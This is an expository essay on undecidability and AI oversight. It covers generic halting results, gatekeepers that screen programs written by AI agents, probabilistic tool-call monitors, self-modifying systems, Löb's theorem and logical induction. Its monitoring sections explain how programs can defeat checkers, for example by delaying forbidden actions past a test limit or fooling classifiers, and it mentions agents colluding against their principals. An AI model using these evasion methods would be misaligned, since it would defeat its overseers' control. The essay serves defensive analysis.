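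Suppose an algorithm never erred and its undecided share shrank exponentially. For large n, the copies of M would outnumber the undecided programs, so the algorithm would have to decide at least one copy. We could then find out whether M halts by running the algorithm on all the copies in parallel and waiting for an answer. This would work for every M and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no algorithm that never errs can make its undecided share shrink exponentially. Alexander Rybalov published this result in 2007, and Valmari notes that it holds whatever the tape looks like. A better algorithm might still improve on the fourth-root rate estimated above.

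If copies of each program make up a share that does not shrink, no algorithm can achieve a success rate that tends to 100 per cent, even slowly. Calude and Desfontaines construct such a language by letting every odd number stand for program 1, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 for program 2, every number divisible by 4 but not by 8 for program 3, and so on, so that program k takes up a share of 1/2^k. Any generic set must contain at least one copy of every program, so an algorithm that decided halting on a generic set it could recognise would decide halting for all programs.

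Rybalov (2024), in *Generically undecidable and hard problems*, describes the general technique as grouping inputs into large sets, where all the inputs in a set have the same answer. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) used it in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* to construct problems that are undecidable on every generic set. They also constructed problems that are undecidable on every non-negligible set, so these have no equivalent of the 13.5 per cent warm-up.

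### Optimal languages

The language of Calude and Desfontaines is also rigged, this time against the checker. A program that took 20 bits to write may need about a million in their language. To exclude tricks in either direction, researchers turned to optimal languages, which waste almost no space. Bienvenu and colleagues call a language optimal if, for every other language, there is a constant c such that any text an n-bit program prints in the other language is also printed by some program of at most n + c bits in the optimal one. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because it doubles the length of every program. An *effectively* optimal language also has, for every other language, a compiler that translates each program and adds at most c bits.

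Nancy Lynch proved the first results of this kind in 1974. In 2005 Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler studied languages in which copies of each program make up a constant share of the programs at every large size. According to Valmari, they showed that every checker that always answers yes or no is wrong on more than some fixed share of cases at infinitely many sizes. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in an optimal language, no algorithm's share of failures, counting both wrong and missing answers, tends to zero.

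Their proof uses H, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone given H and n can run all these programs until H of them have halted, list what they printed, and choose a text that is not on the list. No program of at most n bits prints that text. But if H had a description much shorter than n bits, a program of at most n bits could use it to print the text, which is a contradiction.

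Now suppose a checker fails on only one program in 2^d. Counting its "halts" answers estimates H to within roughly 2^(n−d), and writing down the correction takes about n − d bits. The checker's code adds a fixed number of bits, and stating d adds a few more. If d were large, this would describe H in fewer bits than is possible. So d has an upper limit for each checker, and its failure rate has a lower limit above zero.

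If an algorithm may give wrong answers, and not just abstain, then for any tolerance ε some algorithm fails on at most a share ε of programs at infinitely many lengths. It runs all programs up to a certain length until a preset fraction have halted, then classifies the rest as never halting. Bienvenu and colleagues show that a suitable fraction exists but give no way to find it. The fraction of programs that halt also does not converge as the length grows, so an algorithm that does well at some lengths does badly at others.

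A checker that never errs can't do even this in an effectively optimal language. For any string x of n bits, a program can search for a short description of x by running all programs of fewer than n/2 bits in parallel until one prints x. Only about 2^(n/2) such programs exist, so with n = 100 the search succeeds for fewer than one string in 10^15 and runs forever for the rest. A checker that always guessed "runs forever" would almost never be wrong about these searches, but a checker that never errs can confirm that answer for only finitely many strings. Otherwise a short program could go through strings of more than two million bits until the checker confirmed one, and then print it. That would be a contradiction, because the confirmation means that no program of under a million bits prints that string.

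In an effectively optimal language, the search program for any n-bit string is at most n + c bits long, where c is a constant. These searches therefore make up at least 1 in 2^(c+1) of all programs of at most n + c bits. For all sufficiently large n, the error-free checker must leave nearly all of these searches undecided.

These constants can be extremely small. Valmari similarly proves that every error-free checker for C++ programs paired with input files leaves at least a fixed share of the pairs undecided at all large sizes. The result assumes unlimited memory and excludes comments, which would otherwise fill most long programs. His proof builds a program that contains the checker and guarantees a share of 1/256^(s+1), where s is the size of that program in bytes. If s is 1,000, the guaranteed share is less than one in 10^2,400. The true share could be far higher, but the theorem is also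 consistent with nobody ever coming across an undecided pair.

### What a claim about "most inputs" must specify

Suppose a company advertises a checker that never errs and decides 95 per cent of submitted programs. If 95 per cent of those programs fail to compile, the checker could meet this claim by recognising syntax errors and abstaining on the rest. The claim is informative only if the company says where the programs come from and how many of those that compile the checker decides. As in PAC learning, the test programs must also come from the same source as the programs the checker will be used on.

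A limiting success rate also guarantees nothing about programs of practical size. A checker could abstain on every machine with fewer than a trillion states, follow Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm on the rest, and still have a success rate that tends to 100 per cent. Likewise, the negative theorems do not rule out a checker that works well at practical sizes, as Valmari's C++ bound illustrates. Users need to know how often a checker succeeds on programs of the size they run, within the time they can wait.

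People who use the checker also need to know whether it abstains or guesses on programs outside the easy set. Calude and Desfontaines observe that the size of the easy set gives no reason to prefer "halts" or "does not halt" as the answer for a program outside it.

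## Screening the programs an AI agent writes

AI agents do much of their work by writing and running short programs. A gatekeeper that screens these programs must decide from the code alone whether each one may run. High success rates on random programs are only partly reassuring, because the agent chooses what to submit, and an attacker who has taken control of the agent may write a program designed to get past the gatekeeper.

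### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no gatekeeper can predict harm correctly for every program. The proof works like the squaring example for Rice's theorem. For any Turing machine T and input I, there is a program that runs T on I, with no effect outside the computer, and then carries out a harmful action. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect predictor of harm could solve the halting problem.

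*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* concludes that nobody can compute a strategy that blocks a superintelligence's actions when they would harm people and allows them otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine and has at least one harmful operation available. These assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also simulate any Turing machine, yet people can establish that many of the programs on it are harmless. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

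Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs, but argue, without proving it, that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change could not operate within such restrictions. This judgement about usefulness is less convincing for an agent that writes short scripts to process invoices. Their definition of containment is also demanding. A strategy that blocks every action prevents all harm, and fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless actions.

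### Rules that evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle starts from the same reduction and asks what a gatekeeper can still establish. His paper is a single-author preprint, but most of its proofs are short and use standard methods. He requires every verdict to rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. For example, the number of steps after which a program performs a forbidden operation can certify that it does so. A rulebook is a method of checking certificates. It is sound if it never certifies a program wrongly, and complete if every program of the right kind has a certificate.

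Suppose a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. We can prove any violation by running the program until it occurs, but no sound system of checkable proofs can certify every program that complies. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that simulates the machine and performs the forbidden operation if the simulation halts. A proof that this program complies would also prove that the machine never halts, and no sound system of checkable proofs can prove this for every machine that runs forever.

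The program can look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program that tests even numbers in turn, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds a counterexample, is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved it, and mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. In Pérez-Acle's experiment, this program passed a test that ran it for a million steps. The same kind of test took 1,001 steps to catch a program that looked for a square of at least one million.

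Evidence cannot always confirm that a program preserves confidentiality, nor that it violates it. Pérez-Acle's rule is that a program must publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. If the two runs publish different numbers in the same position, watching them reveals the leak. But a program can also leak by staying silent. Suppose it publishes 0 immediately when the secret is 0, but when the secret is 1 it publishes 0 only after some simulated machine halts. If the machine never halts, the silence reveals the secret, but no finite record can distinguish it from a delay. Compliance can be just as hard to confirm, because a program might publish its secret only once a simulated machine halts, and no finite record can always rule that out.

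Screening also cannot always confirm whether a program follows or breaks the rule "eventually answer every request". A program might simulate a machine and answer only once it halts, so to confirm that the program never answers, a screener would have to confirm that the machine runs forever. Compliance can be equally hard to confirm. Suppose a program responds to request number n by simulating the machine for n steps, then answers if the machine is still running and loops forever if it has halted. This program follows the rule only if the machine never halts. If the machine halts at step one billion, the program answers every request before number one billion and none from that one on.

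Pérez-Acle also characterises the rules about visible behaviour for which evidence can confirm compliance. Compliance is confirmable exactly when some finite record of events permanently establishes it and an algorithm can list all the records that do. "Calls the audit function on input 0" is such a rule, because nothing the program does later can undo the call. He recommends writing requirements in this form where possible. The drawback is that the rule doesn't limit what the program does after the call. A program that does nothing also violates every such rule, and evidence can't confirm every violation, because a program that has been silent so far may still make the call.

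### The safe program that a rulebook omits

For every sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program q that the rulebook can't certify. This program is closely related to Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel program. q checks every possible certificate in turn and performs the forbidden operation if the rulebook accepts one as proof that q is safe. Accepting one would therefore make q unsafe, so a sound rulebook never does, and q searches forever without performing the operation.

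The program q consists of the rulebook's checking code and a fixed wrapper, so if the checking code has n bits, q has n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. The wrapper added about 940 characters each time, and none of the certifiers approved the q built from it.

Omitting q does the user no harm, because q never produces any output. A sound rulebook for safety must omit infinitely many safe programs, but the theorem does not show how many of them anyone would want to run.

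### A time limit

A gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for T steps if the rule forbids the operation only during the first T steps, or if programs can't run longer than that, as on Ethereum.

Reading the code can't always give the answer sooner than running it, for much the same reason as in Panigrahy and Sharan's graph-search result. Pérez-Acle's program runs the checker on itself and performs the forbidden operation only if the checker permits it, so the checker is wrong whenever it answers early enough for the program to act within the limit of T steps. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor on computers that can simulate one another efficiently. Raising T lengthens the program only by the extra digits needed to write it down, so going from a thousand steps to a billion adds about 20 bits.

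He tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time limit was right every time. Each of the other seven misjudged the program written to defeat it at every limit. One of them simulated only half the limit, and the program written to defeat it waited for the verdict, then performed the forbidden operation three steps after the halfway point. Another searched the code for the forbidden operation, and others always permitted, always refused or tossed a coin.

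A similar limit applies to memory. A checker that is always right about programs using up to m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the checker's length. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself within m bits and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

In the worst case, then, checking a program before it runs can't be much faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. A checker can be faster on every program only if it sometimes abstains or makes mistakes. The sandbox also produces the program's output, which a separate check does not. The sandbox doesn't need to predict what the program will do, because it can recognise the forbidden operation when the program reaches it. It can't detect in the same way that a program will never answer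 a request, because no single event marks that failure.

### Separators

A gatekeeper may not need to classify every program. Let P be the set of programs that comply with the rule, and let O be those that the gatekeeper must admit because users need them. It then needs a set A of admitted programs with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that A contains every program in O and nothing outside P. Such a set is a separator. If the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict, some algorithm must be able to decide membership of A. If it may keep programs waiting indefinitely, an algorithm that eventually confirms every member of A is enough.

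The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which rejects any extension program it can't prove safe, is a separator of the first kind. Proof-carrying code, in which every program comes with a proof that it is safe, gives a separator that can be confirmed. The program's author has to find the proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it. An agent could write both the program and the proof, and an invalid proof would fail the check whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

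Pérez-Acle's theorem that a suitable gatekeeper exists exactly when a separator does is close to a restatement of the definitions. In practice, it is useful for directing attention to O. Suppose an agent only reconciles invoices. Its programs might need to read two tables, loop over their rows and write to one file. A small language with just these operations, and with loops that can't exceed the number of rows, could contain every program in O. The gatekeeper would then only have to check that each submitted program is valid in that language. But if O is all of P, no separator exists for any of the three rules. Making infinitely many safe programs optional doesn't necessarily help, because the obligatory ones may still pose the whole original problem.

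The simplest separators can exclude many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle classified every machine of a certain kind with three, four and five states, for which exact answers are available for comparison. A separator that admits only machines that never mention the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, a separator that admits only machines that never publish anything accepted 35.3 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five.

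Methods that abstain when they lack evidence do better. They settled the safety question for 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions over a small set of registers and constants. They settled the confidentiality question for 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could establish. They made no mistakes on either rule.

### Restricted architectures

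Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply a similar idea to the AI system itself. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen requirement given its inputs. But developers can construct an endless list of aligned systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should therefore build alignment into the architecture, and that they should require the system to reach a final state in finite time.

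Some questions about a system are undecidable even if the system always halts. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that takes a number n and returns 1 if a given Turing machine halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The program always finishes, but to know whether it returns 0 on every input, we would have to know whether the machine runs forever. Limiting the length of the inputs removes this difficulty, because someone could then in principle test every input. Pérez-Acle describes the architectures of Melo and colleagues as having inputs of fixed length. But even with 100-bit inputs, a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

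Proofs about the components could avoid this exhaustive search, provided that combining aligned operations always gives an aligned system. That condition doesn't hold for every requirement. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but a system that reads the file and then sends an email can leak it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that considering only finite machines just moves the problem. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. He argues that a checker can establish that a system is safe on one finite computer, but not on all possible finite computers. Most developers don't need a guarantee that broad. They need to know whether the system is safe on the computers they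 will use, and any fixed limit on memory leaves a finite number of cases. His other objection, that checking even one finite system can take an infeasible amount of computation, is more serious. It agrees with Pérez-Acle's lower bounds, but like them it concerns the worst case.

### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent of them unsafe, and his results show how different typical cases can be from that worst case. The longest programs had 24 instructions. Among the unsafe programs of that length, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Over all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs.

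Most of the unsafe programs misbehaved almost at once, with the median first violation between steps 2 and 6, depending on program length. But the 8-step test missed no unsafe programs of 4 instructions, so a test that is adequate for short programs can become inadequate for longer ones. The figures also leave out programs whose status Pérez-Acle could not establish. These could include programs that ran for a very long time before misbehaving, so the true miss rates may be somewhat higher.

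A hostile author can defeat a fixed-length test without consulting the checker. The 128-step test missed nothing in the random sample, but it would pass any program that counted down for 200 steps before performing the forbidden operation.

The tests for confidentiality wrongly rejected some compliant programs, and longer runs did not remove this error. The tests ran each program twice, once for each value of the secret, and rejected it if the published sequences differed. From 64 steps upwards, the share of compliant programs wrongly rejected stayed at 0.03 per cent for the shortest programs and about 0.37 per cent for the longest. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs at 1,024 and 4,096 steps, more than 5,400 in each case. All of them published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. If one run publishes a 7 every three steps and the other every five,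 the first has published more 7s when the test stops, so the sequences differ.

A more lenient test could compare only as many values as both runs have published. It would accept these programs, but it would also accept a program that published a report for one secret and nothing for the other. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the slower run will ever publish the missing values, which no finite record can show.

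### The probability of a violation across tool calls

A monitor can also check each action while an agent works, and guarantee only a bound on the probability of a violation. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and several partner institutions, developed such a monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. It intercepts each tool call, such as a command to send a file, and computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a policy. If the bound exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor blocks the call.

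In their example, an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b and sends it to an outside company. A classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that a is sensitive and 20 per cent for b. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, sensitive text from a survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that the combined file is sensitive is

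0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool might fail on exactly the kind of sensitive text that a contains. The probability that a is sensitive and the redaction fails could then be as high as 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. If this also happens only when b is not sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30 per cent or more would allow the email under the first calculation but block it under the second.

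To find the exact worst case, the monitor would have to consider every combination of true and false facts, and fifty facts have more than 10^15 combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, about 1,300 numbers for fifty facts. They then look for the highest risk among all values that meet certain consistency conditions. Every probability distribution meets these conditions, but so do some sets of numbers that no distribution could produce. The result can therefore be higher than the exact worst case but never lower.

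The tests used recorded sequences of actions from two agent benchmarks, limited to cases small enough to calculate the exact worst-case risk. At all three thresholds, the method blocked every action whose exact risk was above the threshold and almost no others, taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On one benchmark, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked. Much of this gap came from picking each probability at random from its range. Using the top of each range instead raised the figure to between 83 and 96 per cent.

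These scores measure agreement with the exact calculation, not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues randomly generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates for these tests. In a real deployment, engineers would have to estimate them from labelled examples, and the bound is only as reliable as those estimates. The method also assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often. An attacker who learned to word a document so that the classifier missed its sensitive content would violate this assumption.

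Another difficulty is that the bound can approach 1 on long tasks even when every individual probability is small, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100 per cent, because each file might be sensitive in a different one of 100 equally likely situations. If the files were independent, that chance would be about 63 per cent.

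The monitor also needs to know in advance how each tool affects a file's sensitivity. This is easy to specify for a command that copies a file, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues concede that nobody can specify it in advance for arbitrary scripts that an agent writes as it works. For such scripts, the monitor would need an analysis of the code or a restricted language in which every operation has known effects.

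### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that even a successful certificate loses its value once a system can rewrite its own code. In his model, a modification rule Φ takes a program's text and produces the text of its next version. He assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. He also assumes that a program which never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe when modified. Under these assumptions, it follows from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged.

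He draws from this the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification, so lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers programs whose current safety is unknown, and that alone can make the question undecidable.

His own example illustrates the gap. He calls a program safe if it gives an output on every input, and his modification removes the output for every input except 0, so the new version is never safe. If a system is known to be safe now, we therefore know that it will not stay safe. Whether a program will stay safe is undecidable in general only because no algorithm can always tell whether the original program was safe.

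A program can also be guaranteed to stay safe even if it keeps changing. Suppose a program is safe if it returns some number other than 5 on input 0, and each modification adds 1 to all its outputs. This meets the conditions of the theorem, since one modification makes a program that returns 4 on input 0 unsafe. But a program that always returns 6 will return 7, then 8, then 9 and so on, so it is easy to prove that it will never return 5.

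Some modification rules do cause the problem that Gumbau Mezquita describes. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and each new version does on input 0 what the old version did on input 1. Knowing that the current version is safe gives no information about what it does on input 1, which no algorithm can determine for every program. Whether certification can persist therefore depends on which modifications the system may make.

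Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if developers limit the system to a small, fixed set of modifications. A gatekeeper could also treat each new version as a separate submission and install it only if it belongs to the separator A. The system could then keep changing indefinitely within A, but the gatekeeper would reject some safe improvements. This works only if the system can't alter the gatekeeper.

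He also objects that a supervisor weaker than the system will have blind spots, while an equally powerful one will need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The endless chain arises only if every supervisor also modifies itself, which a fixed checker does not. His proof that weaker supervisors have blind spots concerns those that only observe a system's behaviour on some of its inputs. The conclusion is correct for them, because a new version can behave well on those inputs and badly on others. A checker that reads the code, as the eBPF verifier does, can establish facts that hold for every input to the programs it accepts. The check must finish before the new version starts running, or the new version will act unchecked until it does.

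## A reasoner that trusts its own conclusions

A self-modifying system might have to prove that its next version is safe to run. The next version will act on proofs it has not yet found, so the current one needs grounds for believing that whatever the next version proves is true. If both use the same axioms and rules, the current version needs grounds for trusting its own proofs. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Two relaxations replace proof with probability, and the second comes with an algorithm.

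### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that can express claims about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □φ for the claim that T proves the sentence φ. Trusting every proof in T means accepting

□φ → φ, for every sentence φ.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T also proves φ. So T can prove that its proofs of φ would be reliable only if it can prove φ anyway. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove □(1 = 2) → 1 = 2, and so 1 = 2. A consistent T therefore can't prove this general principle. Adding the principle as an axiom gives a stronger system, T′, but the axiom covers only proofs in T. By the same argument, an axiom that also covered proofs in T′ would make T′ inconsistent.

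The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves L, it proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ.
3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check this proof, so it proves □L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

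Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version of the theorem for claims φ[k] about a number k. If a system can verify that, for all large enough k, the existence of a proof of φ[k] within a budget of k implies φ[k], then such a proof exists for all large enough k.

The bounded version can also be useful. DupocBot(k) is a game-playing program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within budget k, that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, such a proof would make both copies cooperate, so for large k the proof exists and they do cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that agents able to read each other's code could collude in this way against the people they work for.

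### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only if T proves that the action is harmless, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. If the agent could foresee everything the successor would do, it could try to prove each action harmless in advance. But people want a successor that can work out things the current agent can't, so the agent can't foresee everything the successor will do. It must therefore base its trust on general properties of the successor, without predicting its actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle.

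The agent does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is harmless. To approve the successor, it needs to prove

□(b is harmless) → b is harmless

for every possible action b. If T proved all these statements, Löb's theorem would give a proof in T that every action is harmless, including the harmful ones. An agent with reliable axioms therefore can't approve its own copy in this way, and researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T proves that the weaker system's conclusions are true. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the agents would lose reasoning power with every generation.

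### Probabilities with a margin of error

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a form of self-knowledge that uses this freedom. They considered a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P itself. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

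if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If one of these probabilities lies strictly between two bounds, a reasoner with these probabilities is certain that it does, however close together the bounds are.

The strict inequalities prevent the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.5. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower margin around 0.5, but it gives only even odds that P(G) is below 0.5. If the principle also covered exact values, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) = 0.5 and therefore that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 and the contradiction would return.

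The reflection principle doesn't fix the probability of every self-referential sentence. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is above 0.5". The principle allows P(H) to be 0, 0.5 or 1. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that T proves the sentence "T proves this sentence". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would settle sentences like H. *How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, an approach modelled on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth.

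The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, described the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. However, Christiano and his co-authors proved only that a suitable P exists, using a fixed-point theorem that doesn't show how to calculate the probabilities.

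No algorithm can compute these probabilities, because P must give probability 1 to everything that T proves and 0 to everything that T refutes. If one could, a program could use it to compute the probability of the sentence "this program prints 1" and then print whatever makes that probability wrong, as in the diagonal argument behind the halting problem.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) relates this difficulty to broader limits on defining and computing probabilities for arithmetic. The language of arithmetic can't define a probability function that gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If the function only has to give 1 to every provable sentence, it can be definable, but it still can't be computable.

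### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this barrier by requiring consistent probabilities only in the limit. It describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities every day while a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, the process might publish everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner may be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though the answer follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory rules out this doubt because it requires a consequence to be at least as probable as its premises. If the digit is a 7, the reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

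The reasoner's probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent. A trader is a program that writes an order each day to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. The order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if it writes its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

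Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's wealth on a given day by valuing its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share every day and, after the theorem appeared, gain 50 cents a day without further risk. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying both costs 90 cents, and one of them must be worth a dollar. A logical inductor's prices must eventually rule out both kinds of profit.

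### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm with three parts.

1. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b.
2. TradingFirm combines the traders into one. It lists every efficient trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. On day n it uses the first n traders on the list, running each with every possible whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so that the total stays finite.
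3. MarketMaker looks at the firm's combined order and finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suitable prices exist because the firm's orders vary continuously with them. If we raise the price of everything the firm would buy and lower the price of everything it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that some set of prices stays unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. MarketMaker searches through rational prices until it finds a close enough approximation to such a set.

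The firm's total gain over all days is less than one dollar. Suppose trader k could exploit the market, making unlimited gains while risking at most b dollars. The firm copies a fixed fraction of trader k's trades, and the rest of the firm can lose at most two dollars, so the firm's gains would have no upper limit either. This contradicts the one-dollar cap, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

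### Calibration over a sequence

The calibration theorem concerns a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A program must be able to write the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, and T must prove or refute every sentence on the list. Given two rational numbers a and b, the selected days are those on which the price of φₙ on day n lies between them, and a day counts only in part if the price is very close to a or b. If this count grows without bound, the share of the selected sentences that T proves either converges to a limit between a and b, inclusive, or doesn't converge but comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some value in that range.

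The second case allows long periods of bad calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a remote digit of π decides whether a whole cluster is true or false. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 per cent is the right price for every sentence. But after a true cluster of a billion sentences, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true. Another theorem rules out lasting bias if an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction in the sequence is due. The average difference between price and truth then tends to zero.

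Calibration alone would be a weak achievement, but logical inductors also learn patterns. If an efficient program lists theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof won't be found until long afterward. If the market can't predict the digits of π any better than random digits, the price of the claim that a particular distant digit is 7 settles near 0.1.

### A sentence about its own price

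For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". If the price fell below 75 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true for each of those days, so a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for it to pay out, and gain at least 25 cents each time. Similarly, if the price kept rising above 85 cents, χₙ would be false on those days and a seller would keep at least 85 cents per share. The same reasoning works for any margin, so the day-n price of χₙ tends to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with any rational number strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8.

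Each χₙ is still either true or false, and computing its price on day n precisely enough shows which. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying just below 80 cents to selling at 80 cents would profit at every price. The continuity condition rules this out, because a trader's order must shrink to zero at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells. The unbiasedness theorem implies that the share of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent infinitely often. After day n, the price of χₙ moves towards 1 if χₙ is true and towards 0 if it is false.

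### Trust in later beliefs

The self-trust theorem compares today's prices with those on a later day f(n), which might be 2n or 2ⁿ. Let Iₙ indicate whether the price of φₙ on day f(n) will exceed a threshold pₙ. It is 0 up to the threshold and rises steadily to 1 at pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive margin. The theorem states that

Eₙ[φₙ · Iₙ] ≥ pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ] − εₙ, where εₙ tends to 0.

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sentences and margins must come from efficient programs, and the thresholds may also depend continuously on past and current prices. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95 per cent, is at least about 95 per cent.

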